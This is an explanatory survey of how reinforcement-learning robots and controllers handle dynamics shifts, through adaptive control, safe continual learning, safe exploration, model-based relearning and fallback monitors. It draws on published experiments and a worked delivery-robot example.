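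Guha and Annaswamy (2021), in *Online Policies for Real-Time Control Using MRAC-RL*, combine an adaptive controller with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The trained policy controls a simulated machine with nominal dynamics, while the adaptive controller makes the real machine follow the simulated one. They prove that the difference between the two machines tends to zero for a class of systems with known structure and unknown parameters, if the policy works well under nominal dynamics. In a simulated task where a drone with weakened rotors had to land on a moving platform, their method outperformed standard reinforcement learning. An earlier paper, *MRAC-RL* (2020), reports that an adaptive layer also improved policies from three learning algorithms without retraining them.

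### A running robot with looser joints

Vernade and colleagues tried a similar combination on Half-Cheetah, the simulated running robot. They used soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a policy for a million steps and then froze it. After another 200,000 steps, they halved the damping in all six joints, as lubricating them might do.

After the dynamics changed, a policy that directly chose the joint torques lost much of its performance, because the same torques now moved the joints too far. The robot's running style was still suitable, so Vernade and colleagues also trained a policy to choose desired joint angles, which a simple controller turned into torques. With fixed controller gains, this policy did only slightly better than the first. When the controller could adapt, it brought the joints' behaviour back towards normal, and the same frozen policy could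 run effectively again.

The researchers had to depart from the textbook method because the robot's feet hit the ground in ways that a linear reference model can't reproduce, which made the ordinary tracking error large and uninformative. They replaced it with the error of a one-step prediction, and so lost the stability guarantee. They also used a step size of 10⁻⁷ to avoid instability and limited how far the gain could move.

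The test favoured the adaptive controller because Vernade and colleagues knew that only damping would change and adapted only the gain that compensates for it. After an unknown fault, the controller would have to adjust several gains at once or first identify which one to adjust. The experiment also measured the robot's performance, not safety violations, so it doesn't show how many falls or collisions a robot might have while its gains settle.

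### Shifts that the controller can't cancel

The adaptive controller can restore the old behaviour only if some setting of its gains would do so. Control engineers call this the matching condition. For a weakened motor, Guha and Annaswamy's version requires

λk = 1

where λ is the share of normal force that the motor still produces and k is the factor by which the controller multiplies its commands. A motor at half strength needs k = 2, and one at a tenth needs k = 10. A dead motor has λ = 0, and no value of k solves the equation. Their proof therefore assumes that λ is above zero.

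Real motors also have a maximum output. Suppose a joint needs a torque of 0.8 and its motor accepts commands up to 1. If the motor drops to half strength, the controller would have to command 1.6, but the command is capped at 1, so the motor delivers only 0.5. The tracking error persists, and the update rule may keep raising the gain even though the motor can't do more. When the load drops, the oversized gain can make the joint overshoot. The linear demonstration by Vernade and colleagues has no such limit. Its ideal controller responds to a desired angle one radian away with an initial input of 100, whereas Half-Cheetah accepts inputs only between −1 and 1.

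Some adaptive controllers account for motor limits, but they can't make a motor produce more force than its maximum. *Low-Complexity Control Under Input Saturation and Performance Constraints* (2026) assumes that the machine's state stays bounded under any bounded input, which excludes machines that become unstable when their motors reach their limits. One excluded example is a pole balanced upright, which falls regardless of the controller's gains once it leans too far for the motor to push it back.

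Ice limits force in a similar way. In the earlier braking example, the car's tyres have a seventh as much grip on ice as on a dry road. An adaptive brake controller can use the remaining grip well, but it can't stop the car as quickly as on a dry road. The car has to drive more slowly, and the delivery robot has to take another path. A policy that receives an estimate of friction can make these choices if it learned to in training.

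Designers can combine the two approaches. *PACE* (2026) estimates the disturbance acting on a legged robot, uses the estimate to correct the motor torques, and gives it to the policy. The policy is trained with the estimator from the start, so it can learn to change its behaviour as well as benefit from the correction.

Neither approach is likely to be enough when the robot loses a limb. Adjusting the gain can't restore the missing force, and the old running style may no longer be possible. If every robot in training had all its legs, the policy never learned a gait for a missing leg, so it has no suitable gait to use even with an accurate estimate of the damage.

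## Can an agent relearn without breaking its safety limits?

Relearning can give a robot the new gait it needs after losing a leg, and can handle other changes the designer never foresaw, as long as the task is still possible. However, the agent learns partly by trying actions that turn out badly, and it may lose safe behaviour through catastrophic forgetting.

### The case for learning after deployment

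Engineers usually freeze a policy when they deploy it and retrain it only after its performance drops. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that this "train-then-fix" approach only delays the problem. According to the paper, an agent should never stop learning if it still receives a reward signal after deployment and the world is too complex for it to have found the best policy in training. A draughts program that has solved the game can stop learning, but an outdoor robot usually can't, because seasons and wear change its dynamics, its own actions change its surroundings, people revise its goals, and it meets situations not covered in training.

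Two of the examples are commercial systems. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, learns from their reactions in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. This reduced the number of suggestions by 21% and raised the acceptance rate by 28%. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that learns from live results how to match drivers with passengers. It brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue.

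In both cases, individual mistakes do little harm. A programmer can ignore a bad suggestion, and a badly matched passenger waits a little longer. Even so, Lyft ran extensive experiments before using the system worldwide. The delivery robot gets its clearest evidence of ice by falling, so learning from the same reward signal does it much more harm. Behdin and colleagues make a good case that a frozen policy misses reward, but their commercial examples provide little evidence about whether a physical machine can keep learning safely.

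### Robots that lose and regain limbs

Coursey and colleagues tested eight algorithms on three simulated robots, with five random seeds for each. Half-Cheetah, a running robot, went through eight phases of a million steps each. In each phase it was either intact, missing its back leg or missing its front leg. Ant, a four-legged robot, followed the same schedule but lost two legs at a time. Both earned reward for speed and incurred a cost of 1 for every step above a fixed speed limit, which was about 3.2 metres per second for Half-Cheetah and 2.6 for Ant. Under this rule, a robot that runs badly is usually safe because it is slow.

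The third robot was an arm that had to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat the sequence, with two million steps for each task. A coffee mug stood between the arm and its goal, and the safety cost was the mug's tilt in degrees. Here the task and the reward changed as well as the dynamics.

PPO, the standard algorithm, does not account for safety costs or forgetting. Three constrained algorithms are designed to stay within the safety limit but have no protection against forgetting. CPO restricts each update to keep the expected cost within the limit, while PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID penalize violations and adjust the penalty during training. Experience replay mixes old experience into each update to prevent forgetting, but does not account for safety costs. The other three algorithms use elastic weight consolidation.

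### How elastic weight consolidation works

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method from 2017, makes it expensive to change the network weights that mattered most under earlier conditions. When a phase ends, the algorithm saves the weights and estimates how important each one was. During the next phase, it minimises

loss on the new conditions + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its saved value, Fᵢ is its importance, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. To find Fᵢ, the algorithm samples earlier states and actions, measures how strongly a small change in the weight would alter the log-probability of each action, and averages the squares of these effects. If λ is 10, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the loss when its importance is 2, but only 0.001 when its importance is 0.02. The network can therefore learn new behaviour mainly through weights that had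 little influence on the old behaviour.

EWC preserves whatever the policy was doing, including speeding. Coursey and colleagues therefore tried two ways of adding safety to PPO with EWC. Safe EWC subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward. CF-EWC leaves the reward unchanged but gives moments with a high safety cost less influence on the importance estimates, so that the weights that produce unsafe behaviour can change more easily.

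These are the results on Half-Cheetah. Forgetting is the reward lost between leaving a condition and returning to it, as a percentage of the range between the initial and final reward.

| Algorithm | Final reward | Forgetting | Total safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 24% | 7,368 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 24% | 6,423 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 22% | 6,293 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 17% | 667 |
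| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 28% | 831 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 24% | 577 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 59% | 496 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 18% | 393 |

CPO cut PPO's safety cost by 93% and its reward by 26%, but it forgot far more than any other method. Safe EWC had a slightly higher reward than CPO and a slightly lower cost, though the difference in cost may be due to chance, since Safe EWC's cost had a standard deviation of 452. The two methods differed much more in forgetting. But constrained training doesn't always cause severe forgetting, because CPPO-PID forgot only 24% without any special protection against it.

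EWC alone did little for safety. CF-EWC didn't do much better, probably because it frees weights to change without pushing them in a safer direction. The improvement in safety came mainly from the penalty in the reward. Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the penalty directly to the loss, and suggest that it was too weak there to matter. Their reported figures for that version are all identical to those for PPO with EWC and no safety penalty, so the extra term probably had no effect on the updates. This would happen if the measured cost entered the loss as a constant, because a constant has no gradient.

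The results on Ant favour Safe EWC more clearly. Its safety cost was 312, compared with 801 for the next safest algorithm and 9,181 for PPO, and its reward was close to that of the other constrained methods. Most algorithms were still improving when the sequence ended, so they had little to forget.

On the arm, safety came at the expense of the task:

| Algorithm | Success rate | Total safety cost |
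|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 85% | 68,818 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 25,014 |
| CPPO-PID | 1% | 18,057 |

A mug lying on its side has a tilt of 90 degrees, so Safe EWC loses 450 points of reward on every step until the mug is upright again. The arm may have learned to stay away from the mug, and therefore from the goal behind it. If so, its cost is low partly because it did less of the task. The costs also varied widely, and CPO's had a standard deviation of about 92,000, which is larger than its average.

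### Violations when the conditions change

Safety violations rose at the start of new phases even though the definition of safety stayed the same. On the arm, CPO's violations jumped when the task changed from closing the tap to pushing the button, and jumped again when the same change recurred later in the sequence, despite the agent's earlier experience with it. Safe EWC had no comparable jump, but it completed few tasks.

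Coursey and colleagues got these results even though they told the agents when each change occurred. EWC needs this information to save the weights and estimate their importance at the right time. If a robot had to detect the change itself and did so late, it would save weights that had already begun to adapt to the new conditions. The jumps also suggest that fast detection isn't enough. The CPO agent was told exactly when each change happened and still violated the limit, because it hadn't yet learned how to behave in the new conditions. An agent in that position needs to slow down, or hand control to a fallback, while it relearns.

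### SafeAdapt

The penalty in EWC is soft, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, replace it with a hard boundary. Their method, SafeAdapt, works as follows:

1. An engineer supplies a rule that labels an action as unsafe in a given state if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state in the original task.
2. The algorithm lists every state that has at least one unsafe action, and checks that the trained policy prefers a safe action in all of them.
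3. It finds a box around the trained network's weights, as large as it can certify, within which every policy would still prefer a safe action in all these states.
4. The agent learns the new task with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO. After each update, SafeAdapt moves any weight that has left the box back to the nearest edge.

For example, if a weight starts at 0.50 and the box allows it to move by up to 0.04, SafeAdapt clips an update to 0.57 back to 0.54. Clipping takes almost no computation, and unlike a shield, SafeAdapt doesn't have to check actions while the agent is working.

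SafeAdapt cannot test every policy in the box one by one, so it calculates a guaranteed range for each output of the network. If a weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and its input is 2, their product lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The algorithm passes these ranges through the network, layer by layer, to find the lowest total probability that any policy in the box could give to the safe actions. If a state has M safe actions, a total above M/(M + 1) guarantees that the most likely action is safe. With three safe actions out of four, the total must exceed 0.75. At least one safe action then has a probability above 0.25, and the unsafe action has a probability below 0.25. The ranges become looser in deeper networks, so the certified box can be much smaller than the true set of safe policies.

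In Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a grid without falling into holes. Anisimov and colleagues trained a safe policy on one layout and then adapted it to another with different holes, using ten random seeds. The table shows averages after adaptation.

| Grid | Method | Safe episodes in the old layout | Goal reached in the old layout | Goal reached in the new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | PPO | 10% | 0% | 100% |
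| 4 × 4 | PPO with EWC | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| 4 × 4 | SafeAdapt | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 8 × 8 | PPO | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 8 × 8 | PPO with EWC | 12% | 0% | 100% |
| 8 × 8 | SafeAdapt | 100% | 88% | 88% |

The boundary didn't prevent the agent from learning the new layout on the small grid, but it reduced success from 100% to 88% on the large one. A second game, in which the agent collects safe apples and avoids poisoned ones, shows that a certificate can reveal risks that test episodes miss. After adaptation, all three methods completed every episode of the original game safely. But the policies from PPO and from PPO with EWC preferred an unsafe action in 7% of the states that had one, and were safe only because their usual route avoided those states.

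SafeAdapt's certificate covers only the safety labels of the original task. When the holes move, it guarantees that the agent would still avoid the old holes if the old layout returned, but the agent can fall into the new ones while it learns where they are.

The old labels can prevent a necessary change. Suppose a robot reaches a junction where the left path used to have a hole and the right path was safe. Workers have since repaired the left path, and a flood has covered the right one. If the robot's state contains only its position, every policy in the certified box turns right, into the water. Anisimov and colleagues avoid this conflict in Frozen Lake by adding the current task's number to the state, so the network can behave differently in each layout, but a robot facing an unannounced frost has no such number.

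The guarantee also applies only to the policy's most likely action. PPO picks actions at random during training, so the agent may still try an unsafe one. The method also requires a finite list of states, and its definition of an unsafe action is strict. SafeAdapt couldn't certify any policy that takes the delivery robot's short path, because that path has a 1% risk of a fall even when it is dry.

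### Learning new dynamics from a safe region

A method that prevents violations during learning has to allow for everything the agent doesn't yet know. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, do this with the SageDynX algorithm. It learns from one continuous run, which suits a robot that nobody can carry back to the start after each mistake. The robot begins in a region where it already knows how to stay safe, which for the delivery robot in an unfamiliar frost might be a flat yard.

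SageDynX uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state for each state and action and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. This gives a range for each next state, and the algorithm treats every transition model within these ranges as possible. It then repeats the following steps:

1. It looks for plans that respect the limits under every possible model and end in the safe region.
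2. Among these, it looks for one that would take the robot through a poorly understood state under at least one possible model.
3. The robot follows the plan until it has collected a useful measurement. The algorithm then narrows the ranges and makes a new plan from the robot's current position.
4. Exploration ends when the reward that the robot can be sure of is close to the highest reward that any possible model would allow.

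The robot always has a safe way back but rarely needs to take it before exploring further. Because it doesn't yet know the dynamics, it may not reach the poorly understood state it is aiming for, but Prajapat and colleagues prove that it learns something whether or not it gets there. If the robot follows the predicted course, it reaches that state and takes a measurement there. If it strays far from the course, it must have passed through at least one state where the model was inaccurate, and its measurement there is useful.

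The designer can set the probability that the robot never breaks a limit during the run as close to 1 as desired. In finite time, the robot also finds a policy close to the best one it can reach through safe exploration. It may miss a better policy that it could discover only by first trying something unsafe. For one common type of Gaussian process, halving the permitted shortfall in reward takes roughly four times as many measurements, ignoring logarithmic factors.

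Long plans are a problem if small differences between trajectories grow. If each step can amplify the existing error by 10% and add a new error of up to 0.001, the bound on the total error after 50 steps is 1.16, more than a thousand times the error of a single step. To be safe despite such errors, a plan may have to stay very close to the safe region.

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX in simulation on a racing car and on a drone with unknown aerodynamic effects. They measured how far each vehicle strayed from the course taken by a controller that knew the true dynamics. The accumulated deviation was about a tenth of that for either a controller that didn't learn or one that explored before pursuing the task. SageDynX took 32 milliseconds on average to calculate a sequence of control inputs for the car, which is fast enough for real-time use.

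The proof assumes that the dynamics are unknown but fixed. The algorithm removes models from its set of possibilities and never restores them, so if frost arrives halfway through the run, it may have already ruled out the true model, and the safety guarantee no longer applies. To use SageDynX after a dynamics shift, the robot would have to detect the shift, discard its old measurements and start again in a region that is safe under the new dynamics. A yard that is safe in dry weather may not be safe in frost. The designer must also know limits on the noise and on how complicated the dynamics can be.

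### Relearning inside a learned model

Another way to reduce dangerous trials is to run them in a model. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, tried this with a two-legged robot weighing about 19 kg. They trained its policy in simulation for loads of up to 3 kg, then loaded the robot with 15 kg. In a second test, the robot had to walk on an oil-covered plastic sheet.

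During the original training, they also taught a neural network to predict the robot's next state from its recent states and actions. After the change, they ran 20 policies, most of them saved at different stages of training, on the real robot to collect about 30 minutes of data, which they used to update the network. PPO then continued to train the policy on the updated network's predictions, without further trials on the robot.

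The original policy had failed every real trial under both conditions. The new policies succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on oil. Five trials leave a lot of uncertainty, since a policy that fails 45% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

A larger comparison in simulation included Rapid Motor Adaptation and a policy that the researchers retrained after estimating the new mass and friction:

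| Method | Success with 15 kg load | Success on slippery ground |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 3% | 54% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 70% | 95% |
| Retraining with estimated mass and friction | 96% | 0% |
| Retraining in the learned model | 97% | 99% |

Retraining with estimated parameters handled the load about as well as the learned model did, but it failed on slippery ground because the estimated friction coefficient was 0.89 when the true value was 0.25. Domain randomisation over a range that covered both changes produced a robot that walked on its knees, which Dai and colleagues counted as a failure.

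Relearning in a model works only if the model is accurate in the states the new policy reaches. When Dai and colleagues trained their network on data from a single policy, it predicted that another policy would walk steadily, but that policy immediately fell over in the simulator. When they collected the same total amount of data from more policies, the normalised return of the retrained policy rose from 0.15 with one policy to 0.42 with 50 and 0.90 with 320.

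The policy can also learn to exploit errors in the model. To discourage this, the network makes several predictions for each step, and the policy loses reward when they disagree. In simulated tests on slippery ground, this raised the success rate from 78% to 94%. A penalty ten times as strong lowered it to 60%, probably because the policy became too reluctant to try anything new. The model's errors also accumulate over time. The policy succeeded 94% of the time after practising in imagined runs of 100 steps, or two seconds, but only 13% after runs of 1,000 steps.

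The real robot still has to collect the 30 minutes of data under the new conditions. Dai and colleagues argue that their choice of policies keeps the robot controllable, but they leave safe data collection to future work. If a fall would break the robot, collecting the data is the most dangerous part of the method, because the robot has to walk on oil before it has learned how to.

### Relearning on the real machine

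In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) let a robot arm keep learning after moving its policy from a randomised simulation to the real machine. They used EWC to preserve the original policy and a constrained algorithm, PCRPO, to control the safety cost. PCRPO works only on reducing the cost when it is well above the limit, and only on raising reward when the cost is well below the limit. In a band around the limit, it works on both and removes the conflicting part of any reward update that would also raise the cost.

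In their first task, the arm had to reach a target without turning its joints too far. It adapted to four targets in turn, with 100 episodes for each and a safety limit ten times stricter than in simulation. Josifovski and colleagues compared versions with and without each part of the method:

- When the arm adapted for reward alone, it learned to move faster, overshot the target and hit its joint limits. It didn't recover, and EWC didn't prevent this.
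- With the safety constraint but without EWC, it adapted quickly to the current target but did worse on the others.
- With both, it adapted more slowly, but this was the only version that improved on the original policy across all four targets.

On a harder task, picking up a box, the full method raised the real arm's success rate from 20% to 60% and reduced its average collision cost from 0.1 to zero. In a realistic simulation, success rose from 20% to 40%. These figures are averages over five training runs. If each run contributed only one attempt, the real arm would have gone from one success to three, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

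The arm could learn on the real machine partly because a simple fallback limited the damage. In the first task, the episode ended as soon as a joint reached a preset limit. In the second, the robot stopped after a collision, and the joint limits were 10 degrees short of the mechanical ones. Stopping makes learning much less dangerous for an arm bolted to a table, but it wouldn't help a walking robot that has already lost its balance.

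The method also assumes that the real dynamics stay within the range used in simulation, and it can't detect when they leave it. This makes it better suited to wear or a small calibration error than to a missing limb.

### Dynamic regret

Mathematical work on agents that keep learning in a changing environment often measures their performance by dynamic regret. This is the total reward that an agent loses compared with an ideal agent that always knows the current dynamics:

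dynamic regret = Σₜ (Vₜ* − Vₜ)

Here Vₜ is the value of the agent's policy in episode t, and Vₜ* is the value of the best policy that stays within the safety limit under that episode's dynamics.

Suppose the delivery robot makes 500 dry trips followed by 500 frosty ones, and takes the short path for the first 20 frosty trips before switching to the long one. Its expected reward on each of those 20 trips is −1 instead of the 6 it would get on the long path, so its dynamic regret is 20 × 7 = 140. Ordinary regret compares the robot with the best single policy for all 1,000 trips, which is to always take the long path. That policy earns 6,000 and the robot earns 7,310, so the robot's ordinary regret is −1,310, which hides the 20 bad trips.

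No agent can keep its dynamic regret low if the dynamics change completely in every episode. Theorists therefore express their bounds in terms of a variation budget, which limits the total amount of change:

Σₜ maxₛ,ₐ ‖pₜ₊₁(· | s, a) − pₜ(· | s, a)‖₁ ≤ B

Each term in the budget is the largest L1 error between the dynamics of one episode and the next, measured as in the simulation lemma. If the reward or the safety cost also changes, it needs its own budget. A frost that raises the fall risk from 0.01 to 0.10 uses 0.18 of the budget. A slow freeze that raises the risk by the same amount over 90 trips also uses 0.18. Ten such frosts and ten thaws use 3.6.

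One simple way to handle a limited budget is to restart learning at regular intervals, so that old data can't mislead the agent for long. Suppose that an algorithm loses about √W in total over W episodes while it learns fixed dynamics. Suppose also that any change within a block of W episodes costs it up to the size of that change in every episode of the block. Over T episodes, the total loss is then about

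T/√W + WB

Shorter blocks keep less outdated data but waste more experience. With T = 1,000 episodes and a budget of B = 1, the best block length is about 63 episodes and the total loss is about 189. With T = 8,000 and the same budget, the best length is about 252 and the loss is about 756. The loss grows fourfold while the number of episodes grows eightfold, so the average loss per episode halves, and it approaches zero as T grows.

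Like a limit on average cost, a bound on the total safety violation can permit serious harm soon after a shift. Each icy trip on the short path is 0.08 falls over the limit of 0.02. If the measure lets safe trips offset unsafe ones, four trips on the long path cancel out each icy trip, even one on which the robot fell. A stricter measure counts only the excess over the limit, so later safe trips can't reduce the total.

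Even a bound on the stricter measure may allow many falls. If the bound on total violation is √T, the robot may accumulate 100 units of violation over 10,000 trips. That is enough for 1,250 consecutive trips on the icy short path, with 125 expected falls, all of which could come in the first weeks of frost. The bound would still count as a success in theory, because the average violation per trip approaches zero as the number of trips grows.

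Averages of this kind also make sense only if the robot survives to make the later trips. If one fall can destroy it, the designer needs a limit on the probability of any violation during the whole run, like the one Prajapat and colleagues prove for fixed dynamics. To extend such a guarantee to changing dynamics, the designer would have to know in advance at least one region and a way of behaving there that will stay safe after the change.

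## When should an agent fall back, and when should it relearn?

Suppose the delivery robot has 1,000 trips left when the frost arrives, and the frost lasts through all of them. The short path is now worth −1 per trip, with a 0.1 chance of a fall. The long path is worth 6 per trip, with no falls, and waiting is worth 0.

| Response | Total expected reward | Expected falls |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old policy | −1,000 | 100 |
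| Always take the long path | 6,000 | 0 |
| Take 5 short trips, then wait for good | −5 | 0.5 |
| Relearn over 30 short trips, then take the long path | 5,790 | 3 |
| Take 5 short trips, wait for 50 while relearning offline, then take the long path | 5,665 | 0.5 |

The robot that always takes the long path ranks first partly because the count leaves out the dry trips before the frost, when that robot earned less than the others.

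The robot that relearned offline earns 125 less reward than the one that relearned on the ice, but it falls 2.5 fewer times. These totals already include a penalty of 100 per fall. If the penalty were more than 150, perhaps to account for repairs, the robot that relearned offline would also earn more reward.

The ranking depends on the assumptions. If the frost covers the long path too and raises its chance of a fall to 0.08, that path is worth 0.92 × 6 − 0.08 × 100 = −2.48 per trip, and waiting is best. If waiting also carries a penalty of 3 per trip, perhaps because the parcels contain medicine, even the short path is better than waiting.

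| Response | Total reward if the long path is icy | Total reward if waiting also costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old policy | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Always take the long path | −2,480 | −2,480 |
| 5 short trips, then wait | −5 | −2,990 |
| 30 short trips, then the long path | −2,436 | −2,436 |
| 5 short trips, 50 waits, then the long path | −2,349 | −2,499 |

The relearning robots do badly here because they learned about the short path and assumed that the long one was still safe. In the last column, the old policy earns the most, but the robot still falls 100 times. A limit of 0.02 falls per trip rules out both paths, so the robot has to wait, however little that earns, and someone else may have to deliver the medicine.

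An agent that learns when to fall back is also sensitive to the reward for doing so. In the maze experiment by Arora and colleagues, a fallback reward of 0.1 was too low for the standard algorithm, and 0.3 was too high. At 0.2, close to its initial success rate, the model still reached the goal sometimes, but it mostly fell back and stopped improving.

### What decides the choice

A fallback is most useful when the agent has somewhere safe to stop. The delivery robot can stay at home, but a humanoid robot in the middle of a somersault has no safe place to stop. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026) presents a system called VAPS that chooses between finishing the movement, aborting it and falling in a way that protects the robot. It is based on the premise that the robot's safety depends on its controller as well as its state, since one controller may be able to recover from a pose that another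 can't.

The right response also depends on how quickly harm can occur. In the first table, both robots that stop after five trips have already faced an expected half a fall, and no response that begins after detection can remove that risk. If that risk is unacceptable, the robot has to be cautious before the frost arrives. When harm builds more slowly, as with a growing queue of jobs at a server, a monitor has time to react.

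If the agent can detect the shift and its policy was prepared for it, a small adjustment may be enough. *Code to Control* (2026) tested this on Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes. A language model wrote the control program, and the researchers changed the game's dynamics in eight ways. The unchanged program failed under five of them. Refitting only its numerical constants restored full survival in three of those five cases and improved the other two. Refitting can't help when the program needs a different structure, just as the robots that lost legs needed a new gait. Preparation also has limits. A delivery robot prepared only for fall risks up to 0.03 still takes the short path in the frost. If the agent can't detect the shift, neither a fallback nor relearning will start in time.

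The value of relearning also depends on how long the shift lasts. With the original numbers, relearning on the ice earns more than waiting only if the frost lasts at least 35 trips, and relearning offline does so only if it lasts at least 56. The robot doesn't know the duration in advance, but it can start relearning offline while it waits. If the frost ends early, it loses little except computing time.

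Jin and colleagues placed a temporary gate across an agent's learned path, and without retraining the agent hit it on the second step. After retraining, it reached the goal in 13 steps, though not by the best possible route. They note that the outcome could be very different if the gate moved or opened at another time, so a relearned policy can also go out of date.

Finally, the designer has to ask whether the agent can relearn away from the live system. Vernade and colleagues point out that standard actor-critic algorithms optimize the final policy without accounting for performance during learning. Daneshmand and colleagues give learning from recorded data as the alternative to their method when no falls during training are acceptable. But the agent needs enough data from the new conditions. The offline relearner in the table succeeds only because the example assumes five icy trips provide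 enough information. The two-legged robot that relearned to walk on oil needed about 30 minutes of real data.

### Relearning behind a safe default

The most complete combination of these responses comes from research on computer systems, where conditions change constantly and most mistakes can be reversed. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems*, Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022) studied a simulated proxy that distributes incoming jobs among servers. One job in ten takes ten times as long as it should. If a job is late, the proxy can send a duplicate to another server and use whichever result arrives first.

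Every half second, the agent chooses how long to wait before duplicating a job, from 3 to 300 milliseconds, or turns duplication off. Early duplicates reduce delays when the servers have spare capacity but lengthen the queues when they are busy. A change in traffic therefore acts as a dynamics shift, because the same choice has a different effect. The system responds with three components:

1. A detector classifies the traffic by how often jobs arrive and how large they are.
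2. Each kind of traffic has its own expert policy. When a new kind appears, the system explores once and trains a new expert.
3. A monitor turns off duplication when any queue exceeds 50 jobs. The agent regains control when every queue is below 3.

The third part resembles the Simplex architecture, and the wide gap between 50 and 3 prevents rapid switching between the two controllers.

*How Reinforcement Learning Systems Fail and What to do About It* (2022), a workshop version of the work, compares several of the responses in the delivery example by their tail latency, the time within which 95% of jobs finish. A policy trained in advance on different traffic had 188% higher tail latency in one kind of traffic, and 38% higher in another, than a policy trained specifically for each. Learning on the live system could correct this, but without the monitor, latency during exploration could be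 ten times the worst level reached with the monitor.

Here the fallback made learning possible as well as safer, because some runs without it never learned. Once the queues were long enough, every job took more than 300 milliseconds, so every available timeout led to a duplicate and made the queues longer still. Only turning off duplication could drain them. While the agent was trying to discover this, the queues kept growing and took it into states it had never seen.

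Separate experts also prevented forgetting. When traffic changed slowly, they did much better than a single policy, even one that received information about the traffic. This held even when the detector was wrong 10% of the time. When traffic changed very quickly, the single policy with that information did equally well, because it kept encountering every kind of traffic during training. Hamadanian and colleagues also tried four ways of storing old experience for a single policy to reuse, but none worked well on every schedule of changes. For example, a small store lost experience from old traffic, and a large one contained too little experience from new traffic.

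They then used recorded traffic from a production web cluster. On a slowly changing recording, the full system's tail latency was 22% better on average than a single policy's, and up to twice as good. A general-purpose change detector, which looks for errors in a learned transition model, failed on the same data. With its default settings it created hundreds of policies, and after tuning it still misclassified the traffic. The successful detector measured quantities the designers already knew mattered, as a thermometer would for the delivery robot.

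In a second case study, on video streaming, the agent gained control gradually. At first it chose the picture quality only where a mistake would do no harm, while a standard rule made the other decisions. As it learned, it took over riskier decisions. A delivery robot could similarly practise on a flat, frosty yard before trying a slope.

A fallback is easier to keep during relearning if it doesn't depend on the policy that is changing. In VAPS, the controllers for aborting and falling depend only on the states in which they take over, so a new main policy requires retraining only the component that predicts that policy's success. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* tested this with 16 versions of a policy saved at different stages of training. With every version, VAPS protected the robot's head without reducing success at the task. This is good evidence that one fallback can work with many policies.

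Designers may also need to keep the fallback after relearning. Daneshmand and colleagues keep their recovery controller permanently. On Go1, a simulated four-legged robot, the controller was still slightly active after 16 million training steps, and keeping it available limited the number of falls.

### When the agent can't learn on the live system

In video calls, an agent has to estimate how much data the network can carry, and experimenting on real customers' calls could ruin them. In 2024, Soni, Das and colleagues, in *Streetwise Agents*, tried adjusting a policy's actions during a call without retraining it. They trained the policy and its critic on recorded calls, then trained a second network to reconstruct short sequences of normal states and actions. During deployment, that network's reconstruction error ρ indicates how unusual the last few steps are, and the system changes the policy's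 action a to

a′ = a + αρ∇ₐQ(s, a)

Here Q is the critic's estimate of future reward, ∇ₐQ is the direction in which changing the action would raise that estimate fastest, and α sets the overall strength of the correction. If ∇ₐQ stays the same, doubling the reconstruction error doubles the correction.

Soni and colleagues tested the method on 11 emulated network conditions, with 30 calls per system in each condition. They scored video quality from 0 to 5. On one network that lost data at random, the unadjusted policy scored 2.59 and the adjusted one scored 3.05, which is 18% higher. A conventional fixed-rule estimator already used in production scored 2.66.

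The conventional estimator beat the unadjusted policy in seven of the 11 conditions, so falling back to it would often have helped, but the adjusted policy beat the conventional estimator in nine. However, the critic was trained on the same recordings as the policy, and the system relies on it most when conditions differ most from those recordings. Soni and colleagues argue that the critic generalises better than the policy. That may be enough when an error means a blurred picture, but it would be a weak reason to rely on the critic when a car has to brake on ice.

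Another option is to extend the agent's preparation until it appears to cover the new conditions. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, do this with a method called UARL. It needs a small set of recordings from the target environment and works as follows:

1. Train a policy and several critics in simulation. The training encourages the critics to agree on normal dynamics and disagree on a slightly wider range.
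2. Measure how much the critics disagree on the recordings from the target environment.
3. If they disagree too much, add the wider range to the training data, continue training and test again. Otherwise, deploy the policy.

On ANYmal, a real four-legged robot, the researchers recorded ten runs with a safe default policy. After training in a simulator that varied the robot's mass by up to 1 kg either way, the critics disagreed too much, so UARL blocked deployment. After more training with variations of up to 3 kg, the new policy passed and walked on three surfaces in 60-second trials with a 3 kg load, without failing. The simulator's default range was 5 kg either way, so the test also avoided some unnecessary randomisation.

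The researchers didn't try the blocked policy on the real robot, so the trials don't show that it would have failed. In a simulated test where they ignored the check, returns were lower when the critics disagreed more. UARL varies only one property at a time, and its check covers only the conditions in its recordings. The default policy also has to be safe in the new environment before anyone can collect those recordings.

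### Blending instead of switching

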